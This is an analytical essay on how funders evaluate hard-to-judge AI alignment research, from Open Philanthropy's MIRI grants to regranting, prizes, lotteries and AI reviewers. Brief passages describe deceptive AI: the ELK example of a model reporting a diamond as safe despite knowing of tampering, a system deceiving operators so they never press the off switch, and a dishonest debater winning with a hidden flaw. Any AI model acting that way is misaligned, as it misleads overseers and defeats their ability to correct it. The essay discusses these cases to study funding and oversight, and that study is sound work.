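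Open Philanthropy also chose the amount to signal to others that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet all its needs. The amount was close to what it expected to recommend for strong academics in the field, though not the very strongest, but it added that MIRI's research alone was worth less than theirs. Donors would have had trouble working this out from the $500,000 figure, because it also covered thanks for past work and payment for staff time. They would have learned much more from even a rough breakdown.

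MIRI did not need the money to keep going. It had at least $2.4 million in reserve and expected to raise $1.6 million to $2 million in 2016, against planned spending of $1.8 million to $2 million. MIRI's agent foundations research would probably have continued at about the same size without the grant, which weakens the argument that Open Philanthropy should fund the work in case the reviewers were wrong. The argument is stronger for the larger grant, which would have changed how much research MIRI did, but Open Philanthropy had rejected it because of the reviews.

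Open Philanthropy saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after a year, and it planned a deeper reassessment after two. To continue funding beyond that, it would probably want a case for the research that was stronger and easier to evaluate, impressive results from MIRI's new machine learning work, or some other new benefit.

### Dewey's 10 per cent

In 2017 Dewey gave HRAD about a 25 per cent chance of applying to advanced AI systems at all. He knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The nearest thing was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he thought this was a much weaker case for HRAD than the one MIRI was making. He also suspected that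 any approximation practical enough to run might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

HRAD also had fewer supporters among AI researchers than Dewey would have expected if it were very promising. Given both points, he estimated about a 20 per cent chance that mature HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI in time, assuming little other alignment research took place. But he was about 75 per cent confident that other research was more promising, especially his preferred approach of training AI on human reasoning. Accounting for that other research lowered his estimate to about 10 per cent, which he considered the right figure for the funding decision.

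He did not give a formula for the last step, but it is possible to see roughly what it implies. If HRAD were useless whenever other research was the better bet, the estimate would be 0.20 × 0.25, or 5 per cent. To get 10 per cent, HRAD has to remain useful in about a third of those cases:

0.20 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3) = 0.10.

Some of the 10 per cent came from MIRI's own confidence. Dewey had talked with its researchers for five years and thought them careful and dedicated, so he felt it would be a mistake to give them only, say, a 1 per cent chance of being closer to the truth than he was. This is reasonable, but most grantees believe in their work, and a funder will tend to give more weight to the confidence of a grantee they have known much longer than the others.

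A 10 per cent chance of being useful does not say how much money a programme should get. The value of a grant is roughly

p × m × V,

where p is the chance that the research would help if it matured, m is how much the money raises the chance that it matures, and V is the value of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grant raises the chance of HRAD maturing by 2 percentage points, while the same sum in a popular area with a 40 per cent chance of being useful adds only a quarter of a point. The HRAD grant is then worth 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 V, and the other 0.40 × 0.0025 = 0.001 V. The less promising research is twice as good a use of the money because so few other people will pay for it.

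Dewey counted this neglect in HRAD's favour, along with MIRI's ability to spend more money straight away. He counted field-building against it. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI, and research that few AI researchers liked would not attract many of them. He wanted enough HRAD work to continue for people to find out whether it was more important than it looked. MIRI's current size seemed about right to him for that, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

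After reading comments from colleagues and MIRI, Dewey thought it very likely that some of his judgements were miscalibrated, though he didn't know which. The numbers are still useful because they show where someone could change his mind. He said the most likely way to do that was to successfully apply an axiomatic description of this kind to a real AI system.

### One very good review

Later that year, Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years. The new annual amount of $1.25 million was two and a half times the 2016 grant and not far below the figure it had rejected the year before. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, this was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year, and MIRI had to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's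 funding, to keep the organisation from depending on it too heavily.

The main reason for the increase was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers and by the machine learning community in general. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who fitted that description so closely and was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Another reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

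The balance of its advisers' opinions still left the funder sceptical after the review, and it would not normally have made a grant of this size because of one review. But the review gave it a more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. The reviewer's qualifications support that modest conclusion fairly well, because they show ability and an interest in the problem. However, a reader cannot tell from them whether the reviewer had any connection with MIRI, or whether the praise was for the mathematics or for its usefulness to AI safety.

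Critics thought Open Philanthropy should have used a panel, but a large enough panel will usually contain somebody who likes the work. Open Philanthropy had consulted 12 reviewers in 2016. If each of 12 people has a 10 per cent chance of praising weak research, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72.

A funder who keeps asking until someone is impressed will therefore usually succeed, even if the research is poor.

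The 2017 review differed from the twelve earlier attempts because it covered logical induction, which MIRI considered better than its earlier work and which none of the outside specialists in 2016 had seen. A warmer reception might just mean that the result was better. Open Philanthropy was also looking for a particular kind of person, so praise from just anyone would not have counted. But it did not publish how many people it approached about logical induction, and the value of the review depends heavily on that number.

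Suppose a funder gives a result a 10 per cent chance of being valuable. Suppose too that a qualified reviewer praises valuable work 40 per cent of the time and weak work 10 per cent of the time. If n people review it independently and exactly one praises it, the odds that it is valuable change by a factor of

(0.4 / 0.1) × (0.6 / 0.9)ⁿ⁻¹.

| People who reviewed the result | Chance that it is valuable if exactly one praised it |
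|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 12 | 0.5% |

With five reviewers, the funder ends up slightly less hopeful than at the start, because four lukewarm reviews outweigh one good one. MIRI would object that even valuable work of this kind rarely impresses people. If reviewers praise valuable work only 20 per cent of the time and weak work 5 per cent of the time, it takes about eight lukewarm reviews to cancel out one good one. A single good review would then count for more, but the funder would still need to know how many people had read the paper.

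A funder can easily keep a list of everyone it approaches, including those who decline or never reply. Two more reviews from people with similar qualifications would have cost very little compared with $3.75 million. Open Philanthropy could also have published the reviewer's reasons as well as their qualifications, which would have let other experts check the argument rather than just count an anonymous verdict.

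### The committee's grants of 2019 and 2020

For the next two grants, Open Philanthropy stopped relying on a single programme officer's recommendation:

| Grant | Amount | Average per year | How Open Philanthropy settled the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | $0.5 million | Staff judgement, partly about the signal it would send |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | $1.25 million | About half of MIRI's budget |
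| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | $1.33 million, on top of the 2017 grant | Average of a committee's votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | $3.85 million | Average of a committee's votes |

*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (Open Philanthropy, 2019) dates the award to February 2019 and includes money that Open Philanthropy added in November. MIRI (2020) calculated that the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 grant would cover about 60 per cent of its predicted budget for 2020 and 2021, more than the half that Open Philanthropy had aimed for in 2017. The two other grants that MIRI announced at the same time totalled only $400,000.

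Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how the votes worked. The members, whom it does not name, were Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations. They read material from the grantees and met to discuss it. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget between the grantees, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals instead of using a majority vote or consensus, to leave room for individual judgement.

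An average of this kind lets one enthusiast increase a grant without persuading anyone else. Suppose four members would give an organisation $1 million and a fifth would give it $5 million. The average is $1.8 million, which is $800,000 more than a majority would probably settle on. A lone sceptic can likewise reduce a grant but cannot block it.

Outsiders cannot tell from the committee's method whether its members thought better of MIRI's research than the 2016 panel had. In explaining both grants, Open Philanthropy wrote only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee had set the amount. It did not publish a new technical review with either grant, or the deeper reassessment it had planned in 2016. The annual amount of the 2020 grant was nearly eight times the 2016 grant, and Open Philanthropy published no more than a paragraph explaining the increase.

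Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it was very uncertain about the right amounts and was overseeing these organisations less than it wanted to. It also said that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deep its investigations had been. Anyone who took the $7.7 million as a sign that experts had changed their minds about agent foundations was making that mistake. Open Philanthropy disbanded the committee in February 2022 and had two of its own teams take over the committee's work.

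### Averages, advocates and programme officers

Most public funders rank proposals by their average score. The NIH, for example, funds proposals in that order until the money runs out, and departs from it only about 5 per cent of the time. A ranking by average is easy to defend to a disappointed applicant, but a proposal that most reviewers find acceptable will beat one that a single reviewer finds brilliant and the others dislike.

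Scientists themselves seem to slightly favour projects that reviewers disagree about. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) gave researchers with a record of NIH funding real project summaries with invented review scores, and asked which projects they would fund. On a nine-point scale, participants would accept an average score 0.1 points worse in return for an increase of 1 in the variance of the scores, which is the difference between a panel that gives only 5s and one split evenly between 4s and 6s. This effect was small, but it was stronger when the project was close to the participant's own field. Participants did not particularly favour projects whose scores fell into two opposing camps. The experiment measured scientists' preferences, so it cannot show that the projects they chose would have produced better science.

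The penalty for taking risks may continue after the first grant. Marginal Revolution's *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025) reproduces the abstract of an analysis of more than 100,000 NIH grants between 1980 and 2015. The analysis used four measures of risk, and riskier grants were markedly less likely to be renewed on every one.

Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, found that at many prominent American venture capital firms, one partner's support is enough to invest in a very young company, even if the others are less keen. The same firms require a majority or unanimity for later investments. A newer version of the paper reports that the firms said they use the one-partner rule to "catch outliers". A start-up that will be worth a fortune may be excellent in one respect and flawed in others, and only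 a partner who notices the excellent part will vote for it.

Research funders have a version of this rule called the golden ticket, which lets a reviewer guarantee funding for one application whatever the others think. According to Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research*, at least two private foundations in Europe are trying it. The ticket works better than accepting any proposal with one good review, because a reviewer who uses it on one application can't use it on another. Without that limit, adding reviewers makes the rule more lenient. If three reviewers each independently have a 10 per cent chance of backing a weak proposal, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

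A programme officer can also overrule the reviewers. The best evidence on this comes from ARPA-E, an American agency for ambitious energy research whose programme directors read outside reviews but make their own recommendations. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals and 165 completed projects. If the agency had funded only the proposals with the highest average scores, 55 per cent of the completed projects would not have been funded. The figure would have been about 69 per cent if the directors had ignored the scores, so they gave the reviews some weight.

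Directors relied mostly on the favourable reviews. Goldstein and Kearney found that a proposal's highest score helped predict whether a director would fund it, but its lowest score did not. Directors were also more likely to choose a proposal that a reviewer had called "creative", even among proposals with the same average score.

The projects that directors funded despite low average scores did about as well as the others at producing publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. However, projects that would have missed out on funding had proposals been ranked by their lowest score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. Goldstein and Kearney could follow projects for at most six years and could not see how the rejected ones would have done with funding. Their results suggest that discretion did little harm in the short run, but they cannot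 show that it found more breakthroughs, which was the reason for having it.

ARPA-E's directors are technical experts who serve for about three years and receive applicants' replies to the reviews before deciding. Foundation programme officers may have less expertise and closer ties to grantees, so the result may not fully apply to them.

### Choosing a rule for long shots

The scale is part of the trouble with averages. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals out of 10. A sound but modest project gets 7, 7 and 7, and a strange one gets 10, 4 and 4, so the modest one wins with an average of 7 against 6. But the reviewer who gave the 10 may have thought the strange project could be a hundred times as valuable as the modest one, and had no way to express that in the score.

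Suppose the reviewers estimate expected value instead. All three put the modest project at 7. The advocate gives the strange project a 5 per cent chance of being worth 1,000, which comes to 50, and the other two value it at 0. Its average is about 17, well above the modest project's 7. The danger is that an overconfident reviewer who wrote 100,000 instead of 1,000 would outweigh the others every time.

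Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, propose asking reviewers to estimate the value of a project's success and its probability separately, then multiplying the two estimates for them. They expect this to stop people from dismissing a valuable project just because it will probably fail. Their example scale for value, 0 to 100, is too narrow when one project might be worth a thousand times as much as another. Nobody had tested the method when they proposed it. Bento et al. (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, have since registered a field experiment to test whether changing the scoring exposes reviewers' aversion to risk.

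Multiplying does not help if the probability is only a guess. Franzoni and Stephan compare a method that has worked in 20 per cent of past attempts with an untried one to which a reviewer assigns 20 per cent for lack of anything better. The scores are identical, but the funder knows much less about the second project. For such cases, they match the type of grant to what reviewers don't know:

| What reviewers cannot estimate | Type of funding |
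|---|---|
| The chance of success | A first payment to reach a milestone, and more if the researchers reach it |
| The value of what the researchers will find | A small grant for a preliminary look, followed by a normal review |
| Both | Money for an institution to use as it sees fit |

Their example is IceCube, a neutrino telescope buried in the ice at the South Pole. Astronomers agreed that detecting neutrinos from outside the solar system would be valuable, but nobody knew if the telescope would work. The original proposal assumed that the ice would be clear enough at a depth of about 500 metres, but the clear ice was a kilometre deeper. The US National Science Foundation first gave the team a small grant to find out if they could drill the holes.

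HRAD looks most like the first row, since a theory that made advanced AI safe would plainly be valuable and the dispute is about whether it would work. As a milestone, Dewey had suggested using this kind of theory to explain or fix a problem in an existing AI system. Reaching it would have been good evidence for HRAD, though missing it would not have proved much because MIRI meant the theory for later systems. A funder could have paid someone to try. Open Philanthropy instead gave general support, as in the last row, and the condition it attached in 2017 was about raising money from other donors.

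For research with a small chance of a very large benefit, a programme officer should probably make the decision and treat one well-argued favourable review as enough for a modest grant with an end date. The officer should fix the list of reviewers in advance and ask the advocate to answer the critics in writing. A substantial increase in the grant should require support from more people, as it does in venture capital when a company grows. By that standard, the 2016 grant was easy to justify, and the 2017 grant should have waited for at least one other enthusiastic reviewer. The 2020 grant needed a new technical review.

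The comparison with venture capital is imperfect because a growing company has sales and customers that sceptical partners can check, while alignment research may have nothing similar to show after five years. Investors also lose only their stake when an advocate is wrong. Franzoni and Stephan assume that failed research rarely does harm. That is usually true of science, but Open Philanthropy believed MIRI's way of communicating had made some mainstream AI researchers dismiss the alignment problem or avoid working on it. An advocate's enthusiasm is a good reason to overrule a reviewer who thinks a project will achieve nothing. If a reviewer thinks the project will set the field back, the programme officer should look into that before making a grant.

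## Other ways to judge research when no panel is trusted

Open Philanthropy picked MIRI first and then looked for people to review its work. A funder can also invite proposals from everyone, hand the decision to someone else, pay only for finished work, draw lots or ask an AI model. Someone still has to judge the research under each of these methods, but the official reviewers often aren't the ones who do it.

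### Open calls with several stages

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, opened the Alignment Project, a fund backed by governments, companies and philanthropists. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came in from 466 institutions. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and the fund had grown to £27 million by then. The process had five steps:

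1. Applicants sent up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would produce and when, and 200 on the budget.
2. UK AISI's "research sponsors" read these and drew up the shortlist.
3. Each shortlisted applicant spent three or four weeks improving the proposal with a sponsor.
4. Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. Sponsors stayed off this panel because they might favour projects they had helped to shape.
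5. A board made the final choice.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for proposals. A proposal had to be relevant to the fund's aims, feasible in the time and budget, and more than a small improvement on existing work. It also had to be "actionable", with tangible outputs and a route to people who could use them, and the team had to appear able to deliver. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that an application had to pass all five.

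Requiring a proposal to pass all five criteria favours tidy projects over strange ones. If a proposal has an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each criterion, it has a 59 per cent chance of passing all five. At 70 per cent each, the chance falls to 17 per cent. Agent foundations research would probably have struggled to meet the "actionable" criterion, since Soares and Fallenstein expected its link to practical systems to come much later.

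Most rejections happened before the expert reviewers saw the applications. About 740 applications failed, roughly 700 of them at the first stage, where results were due one week after the deadline. The panel and the board together turned down at most 41. A strange proposal that a sponsor didn't understand would never have reached a specialist who could explain it.

UK AISI said it had no preference between theory and experiment, but it did not name the reviewers of the theoretical proposals in its account of the round. The fund's advisers include two computer scientists who favour provable guarantees, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln. UK AISI says the advisers' job is to guide the fund's direction, so their presence does not show that a theorist read each theoretical proposal.

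UK AISI made theory easier to review by choosing the problems in advance. For example, many plans for safe AI rely on people or weaker systems supervising stronger ones. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists questions about when such schemes work, when they are provably impossible and how large their errors can get. A complexity theorist doesn't need an opinion about the future of AI to tell whether a proposal is likely to answer those questions, because UK AISI had already decided that the answers would matter. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, it also deliberately chose areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. A reviewer from that community might therefore have picked different problems.

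Open calls take up a lot of applicants' time. If each of the 740 unsuccessful applications took two working days, together they took about six years of work. Applicants rejected at the first stage got no individual feedback. UK AISI told them they could revise and reapply in a future round, but later said in a notice, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

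Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran a less demanding version in 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research on 21 topics, which staff had chosen in consultation with technical advisers. Applicants first wrote only 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. Staff then asked the promising ones for a plan and a budget. A short video call was usually enough to decide on a small grant, while larger grants took more discussion.

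Staff acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas the grant evaluators knew. They starred their favourite topics and warned of a "high bar" for three others, including conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Yet they also thought it quite possible that no current approach would work for superintelligence, which is a reason to want new ones. A high bar makes sense for work that is hard to judge, but the call also encouraged applicants to avoid those topics. If they do, fewer people will learn enough about the topics to evaluate such work next time.

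The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, gives the decision to one named official, the programme director. In a call for its Safeguarded AI programme, technical reviewers scored only the technical parts of a proposal. The programme director used the scores as evidence, and no reviewer could advance or reject an applicant. This suits preparadigmatic research well because a mathematician does not have to judge whether a proposal is relevant, but a bad programme director can do a lot of damage.

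### Delegation

A funder who does not know which experts to believe can delegate grant decisions to someone who may be better able to judge. Manifund, an online funding platform, gives AI safety specialists called regrantors budgets of $100,000 or more. Each regrantor decides alone, usually on grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and the money can arrive within a week. Manifund can veto a grant but expects to defer to the regrantor in most cases. Regrantors ideally spend at least five hours a month on regranting. Large donors pay an extra 5 per cent towards Manifund's costs.

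Regranting avoids the averaging that leads panels to reject unusual proposals, but the funder must then judge who should be a regrantor. Manifund (2025) calls this the most important choice that it and its donors face. It looks for people with "good taste", time to find projects, and contacts that other funders lack. Taste is the hardest of these to assess, because a funder who could reliably recognise good taste in alignment research would need less help judging the research.

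A track record helps less than it seems to. Suppose a good regrantor picks a great project 10 per cent of the time and a mediocre one does so 5 per cent of the time. After ten grants, the good regrantor has a 65 per cent chance of at least one great success, and the mediocre one has a 40 per cent chance. A donor who started at even odds and then saw at least one great success should be only about 62 per cent confident that the regrantor is the good one.

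Manifund's best example is Timaeus, a research group that got its first $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an alignment organisation to which Coefficient Giving granted $160 million. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) calculates that a comparable stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting altogether. This is good evidence that the regrantors spotted something early that a much larger funder later wanted, but weaker evidence that the research has made AI safer.

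The four regrantors' decisions were not independent either. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains that Evan Hubinger funded Timaeus, and that Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd then added money because of his endorsement. Deferring to Hubinger may have been wise, but a donor who treated the three grants as independent judgments would have given his opinion too much weight.

### Ryan Kidd and PIBBSS

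Kidd, who helps run the MATS research programme, gave $25,000 as a regrantor to PIBBSS, which brings academics from other fields into AI safety. He thought other funders were neglecting speculative basic research, which might matter a great deal if alignment proved harder than he expected. But in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024), he wrote that he did not really know how to evaluate such research and would "rather defer to experts", which PIBBSS seemed able to provide.

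Kidd had not examined how PIBBSS chose its researchers. He thought highly of Nora Ammann, but she had recently stepped down as research director, and he did not know her successor, Lucas Teixeira, very well. He gave the minimum the project needed, partly so that other donors would have time to consider it.

The donors had trusted Manifund to choose Kidd, and Kidd trusted PIBBSS. For its summer fellowship, PIBBSS used a selection committee and left the final decisions to the fellows' mentors. The people who judged the research were therefore four steps from the people who paid for it. Each step may have been reasonable, but trusting the wrong people at any step would have affected everything after it.

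In the replies to Kidd's post, the experts also disagreed about how to judge basic research. Ammann wrote that it is hard to tell from theory alone whether theoretical work is making progress. Teixeira wanted quick feedback from experiments on present AI systems, and Kidd worried that PIBBSS was becoming too mainstream. Another commenter, Adam Scholl, doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon would have described their work as dependent on such immediate feedback, and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them. Teixeira thought it would, and that Carnot and Shannon had probably learned a lot from the industry of their day.

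This resembles the old dispute over whether we can learn anything about agent foundations from experiments on current systems. Kidd could delegate the choice of researchers, but by choosing PIBBSS he also committed the money to one side's view.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses several delegates at once. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains how twelve "recommenders" described what each further dollar would be worth to each applicant, discussed the applications, and adjusted their figures.

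Suppose a recommender values each of the first $50,000 for project A at 3 units, each further dollar for A at 1, and every dollar for project B at 2. Given $80,000, the software would assign $50,000 to A and $30,000 to B. Tallinn sets similar values for deferring to each recommender, so the ones he trusts more control more of the money. He can also adjust the final amounts.

One keen recommender can therefore fund a project that the others would ignore. PIBBSS did well out of this in 2025:

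| Who recommended money for PIBBSS | Amount |
|---|---|
| Six recommenders on the Main Track | $12,000 |
| Three on the Freedom Track | $1,002,000 |
| Three on the Fairness Track | $0 |
| A simulated recommender that averaged everyone's values | $0 |

Most of the total was a promise to match other people's donations. Even so, the same application was worth about a million dollars to one group of three recommenders and nothing to the average group, so the choice of recommenders matters at least as much as the quality of the application.

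The process takes six to eight months. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an application is guaranteed consideration only if it first wins a small, fast grant from a "speculator" chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser. More than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had won one. There are about 40 speculators, so an applicant has many chances to find a sympathetic one, but the speculators largely determine which applications the recommenders see.

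Delegates also have only the power the funder lets them keep. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* quotes the company that runs the process as admitting that the 2026 round caused confusion and delays, and that some projects the recommenders wanted to fund did not go forward. The company then consulted a panel of outside organisations on 30 to 35 disputed grants, but the panel could not approve or block any.

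Having many funds does not guarantee many independent opinions. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz were SFF recommenders in 2025, and both are evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a newer fund with a similar process. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz put money into both funds in 2026. A researcher whom this circle distrusts could apply to each fund and be judged by some of the same people.

### Prizes

A prize works best when the organiser can say what would make an entry wrong. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, held a contest in early 2022 on "eliciting latent knowledge". In the contest's example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. The AI may know that a thief has put a photograph in front of the lens, but training it to give answers people approve of might only teach it to report that the diamond looks safe. Entrants had to propose a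 way to train the AI to report what it knew.

In the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest, the organisers looked for counterexamples to each proposal, which were situations where the proposed training would still produce a system that told people what they expected to hear. Counterexamples give judges and entrants something definite to argue about, even though nobody has built the system. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the organisers evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. They promised to publish summaries of the proposals with the counterexamples, so that outsiders could check the judging. The organisers chose the problem themselves, and a counterexample can't show whether it was the right one to work on.

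Answers to vaguer problems are harder to judge. AI Alignment Awards ran contests on corrigibility and on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. It offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry and said that entrants needed no experience in AI safety. It reported that the judges chose seven of the 118 submissions for prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and another five for $1,000 each, and it published the judges' comments on the winners. Either nobody sent in an exceptional idea or the judges failed to recognise one. The comments on the winners can't show which, because a missed idea would be among the losing entries.

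A funder can also reward research after it is finished. The Corrigibility Research Fund (2026) awards prizes without taking applications. Max Harms, its sole manager, looks for good work on research forums and preprint sites and invites suggestions. The funder doesn't have to predict whether a project will succeed, but Harms still has to decide whether the result matters. The researcher bears the risk and needs other income until the prize arrives.

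Harms gives ordinary grants as well. In the first round, he read over 100 applications requesting about $2.5 million and funded eight for a total of $132,000, according to the Corrigibility Research Fund. He is an experienced alignment researcher but had never made grants before, and he described his methods in the fund's *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*. Using one reader is inexpensive and keeps the judgments consistent, but any blind spot he has will affect every application. Publishing his methods gives other people a chance to find it.

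Prizes can also pay for criticism of the funder. Open Philanthropy gave first prizes of $50,000 in a contest for essays on its views about AI. It gave a separate $75,000 to a forecasting tournament whose results it considered the best recent challenge to those views. The funder still judged which challenge was best.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest. Some versions fund the few outstanding proposals first. Reviewers are much better at spotting weak applications than at ranking good ones, so their ranking of the good ones may be mostly noise. A draw takes less work and makes the role of chance explicit.

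Alignment funders already meet the conditions for a lottery among proposals that pass review. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new initiative housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for $1 million. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, reviewers endorsed 91 and the money went to 33 projects. Drawing the 33 grants at random from the 91 would have given each proposal a 36 per cent chance. An applicant who passed review in three such rounds would have a 74 per cent chance of winning at least once. Under a ranking, a proposal that reviewers consistently find odd could come 40th every time and never win.

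Health and humanities funders, including New Zealand's Health Research Council and the British Academy, have tried partial lotteries, mostly for small grants. Such trials can show fairly quickly whether a draw saves reviewers' time or brings in different applicants. Finding out whether it picks better research takes much longer and requires an agreed measure of good research, which the alignment field doesn't have.

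Reviewers still have to decide which proposals pass the threshold for the lottery. If they mistake a good idea for nonsense, it never enters the draw, and a threshold low enough to admit every strange idea will also admit cranks. A lottery also doesn't help when a funder is considering a single organisation, as Open Philanthropy was with MIRI in 2016.

### Conferences and a larger pool of reviewers

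Some funders try to create the missing experts. Clem, who had led PIBBSS's fellowship, replied to Kidd that the lack of a dedicated venue was holding back basic research on agency and minds. Clem also wanted people from outside AI safety to help judge the work. A regular conference or journal gradually builds a pool of reviewers, as editors learn which reviewers notice real problems and some authors who submit papers later become reviewers.

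Meetings can bring people in faster. UK AISI held an invitation-only Alignment Conference in London in October 2025. Geoffrey Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, said in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025) that a main aim was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification working on safety, including people new to it.

Even modest recruitment would help a field this small. Doubling the pool of about 20 potential reviewers for the HOL paper would raise the expected number available from about three to between six and seven, enough for a second opinion on each part of a paper.

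New experts can assess the mathematics sooner than its relevance. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, a write-up of Irving's keynote at the conference, describes two possible worlds. In one, alignment is like computer security, and the system works against its overseers. In the other, it is more like navigation, and researchers have to steer training towards a region of good behaviour. Irving said nobody knows which world we are in. A newly recruited complexity theorist could say whether a defence would hold in the first world, but would have no special insight into whether that is the world we are in.

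A funder can also make the applicants into a reviewer pool. Under the British government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026), anyone who applies for time on its public AI computers agrees to review up to five other applications within three or four weeks. A hundred applicants could produce up to 500 reviews, and the funder wouldn't have to search for specialists. The applicants are also competitors, so the funder has to watch for conflicts of interest. And if they all learned the subject in the same place, their reviews may contain only a few different opinions.

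### AI models as reviewers

AI models are already good enough at mathematics to be useful for reviewing proofs. A model can look for gaps like the ones in *Asymptotic Convergence*, or translate a proof into a formal language so that a proof-checking program can verify each step. The program applies the same rules to every proof, regardless of the author's reputation or how persuasive the writing is.

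A proof checker verifies only the statement it is given. Suppose a paper defines a safe system as one whose operators never press the off switch, and proves that a certain design is safe. The proof may be flawless, but a system that deceives its operators so that they see no reason to press the switch also meets the definition. Someone has to notice that the definition is wrong, and in agent foundations, reviewers' disagreements are usually about the definitions.

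There is much less evidence about how well AI judges questions of that kind. Irving, who has since co-founded Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he wished he could look up how fast models were improving at tasks whose answers nobody can easily check, but knew of no source for this. He also said that when models debate each other, their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours.

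Having two AI reviewers argue opposite sides may not help. Irving described experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which two people debated the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who did not know it. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither the judge nor the honest debater could find. A funder reading an AI's defence of a new theory of agency could easily be in the same position, and no experiment would eventually reveal the answer, as one could in physics.

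Manifund tried AI grant evaluation on a small scale by asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank Manifund's past grants. Manifund thought the ranking was pretty good, and put six of Claude's top eight on its own list of successes. This is weak evidence that AI can judge proposals, because several of the projects were already well known when Claude ranked them. The test also measured agreement with Manifund's staff, who had seen the ranking before they settled their list.

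A funder could run a better test by taking unpublished papers, planting a conceptual mistake in some of them, and comparing how often models and specialists find the mistakes. MIRI's 2016 papers would not work, because the reviews and replies are public and a model may have learned them. The funder should also count false alarms, since a reviewer who objects to everything will find every planted mistake.

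Until someone has results like that, AI is safer as a source of objections than as a judge, because a person can check a concrete objection without trusting the model but can't check a bare score for "promise". For example, a model might produce a case that meets a paper's definition but is obviously unsafe, or find an earlier theorem that the authors missed.

Cheap AI also helps applicants write more proposals. Coefficient Giving already filters out apparently AI-generated submissions to Project Tailwind, its 2026 call for founders of new safety organisations. A funder that uses AI to screen applications should have a person read a random sample of the rejected ones, because a strange but good idea may look like a bad one written by AI.

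### Which method suits which work

| Kind of work | Method to try | Who ends up judging | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated problem in an established discipline | Open call with specialist reviewers | Specialists judge the proposal; whoever wrote the topic list judges relevance | Early screening removes unusual ideas |
| A small first project by a little-known researcher | A regrantor | One person | The money stays within that person's circle |
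| Basic research that the funder cannot follow | Several delegates from different backgrounds, with separate budgets | The delegates, and the funder who chose them | They share the same assumptions |
| A puzzle that a counterexample can settle | A prize with published judging | The organisers, with outsiders able to check | The puzzle is the wrong one |
| Useful work that is already finished | A retrospective prize | The prize-giver | Only people with other income can do the work |
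| Many sound, small proposals | A partial lottery | Whoever sets the threshold | Good ideas fall below it |
| A theory that will take many years | A conference or journal, alongside grants | A growing pool of reviewers | The pool adopts the founders' blind spots |
| A finished proof | An AI model and a proof checker | The checker, for the steps; a person, for the definitions | A correct proof of the wrong statement |
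| A new definition or a philosophical argument | AI to find objections, then people with opposing views | Those people | A persuasive argument whose flaw nobody can find |

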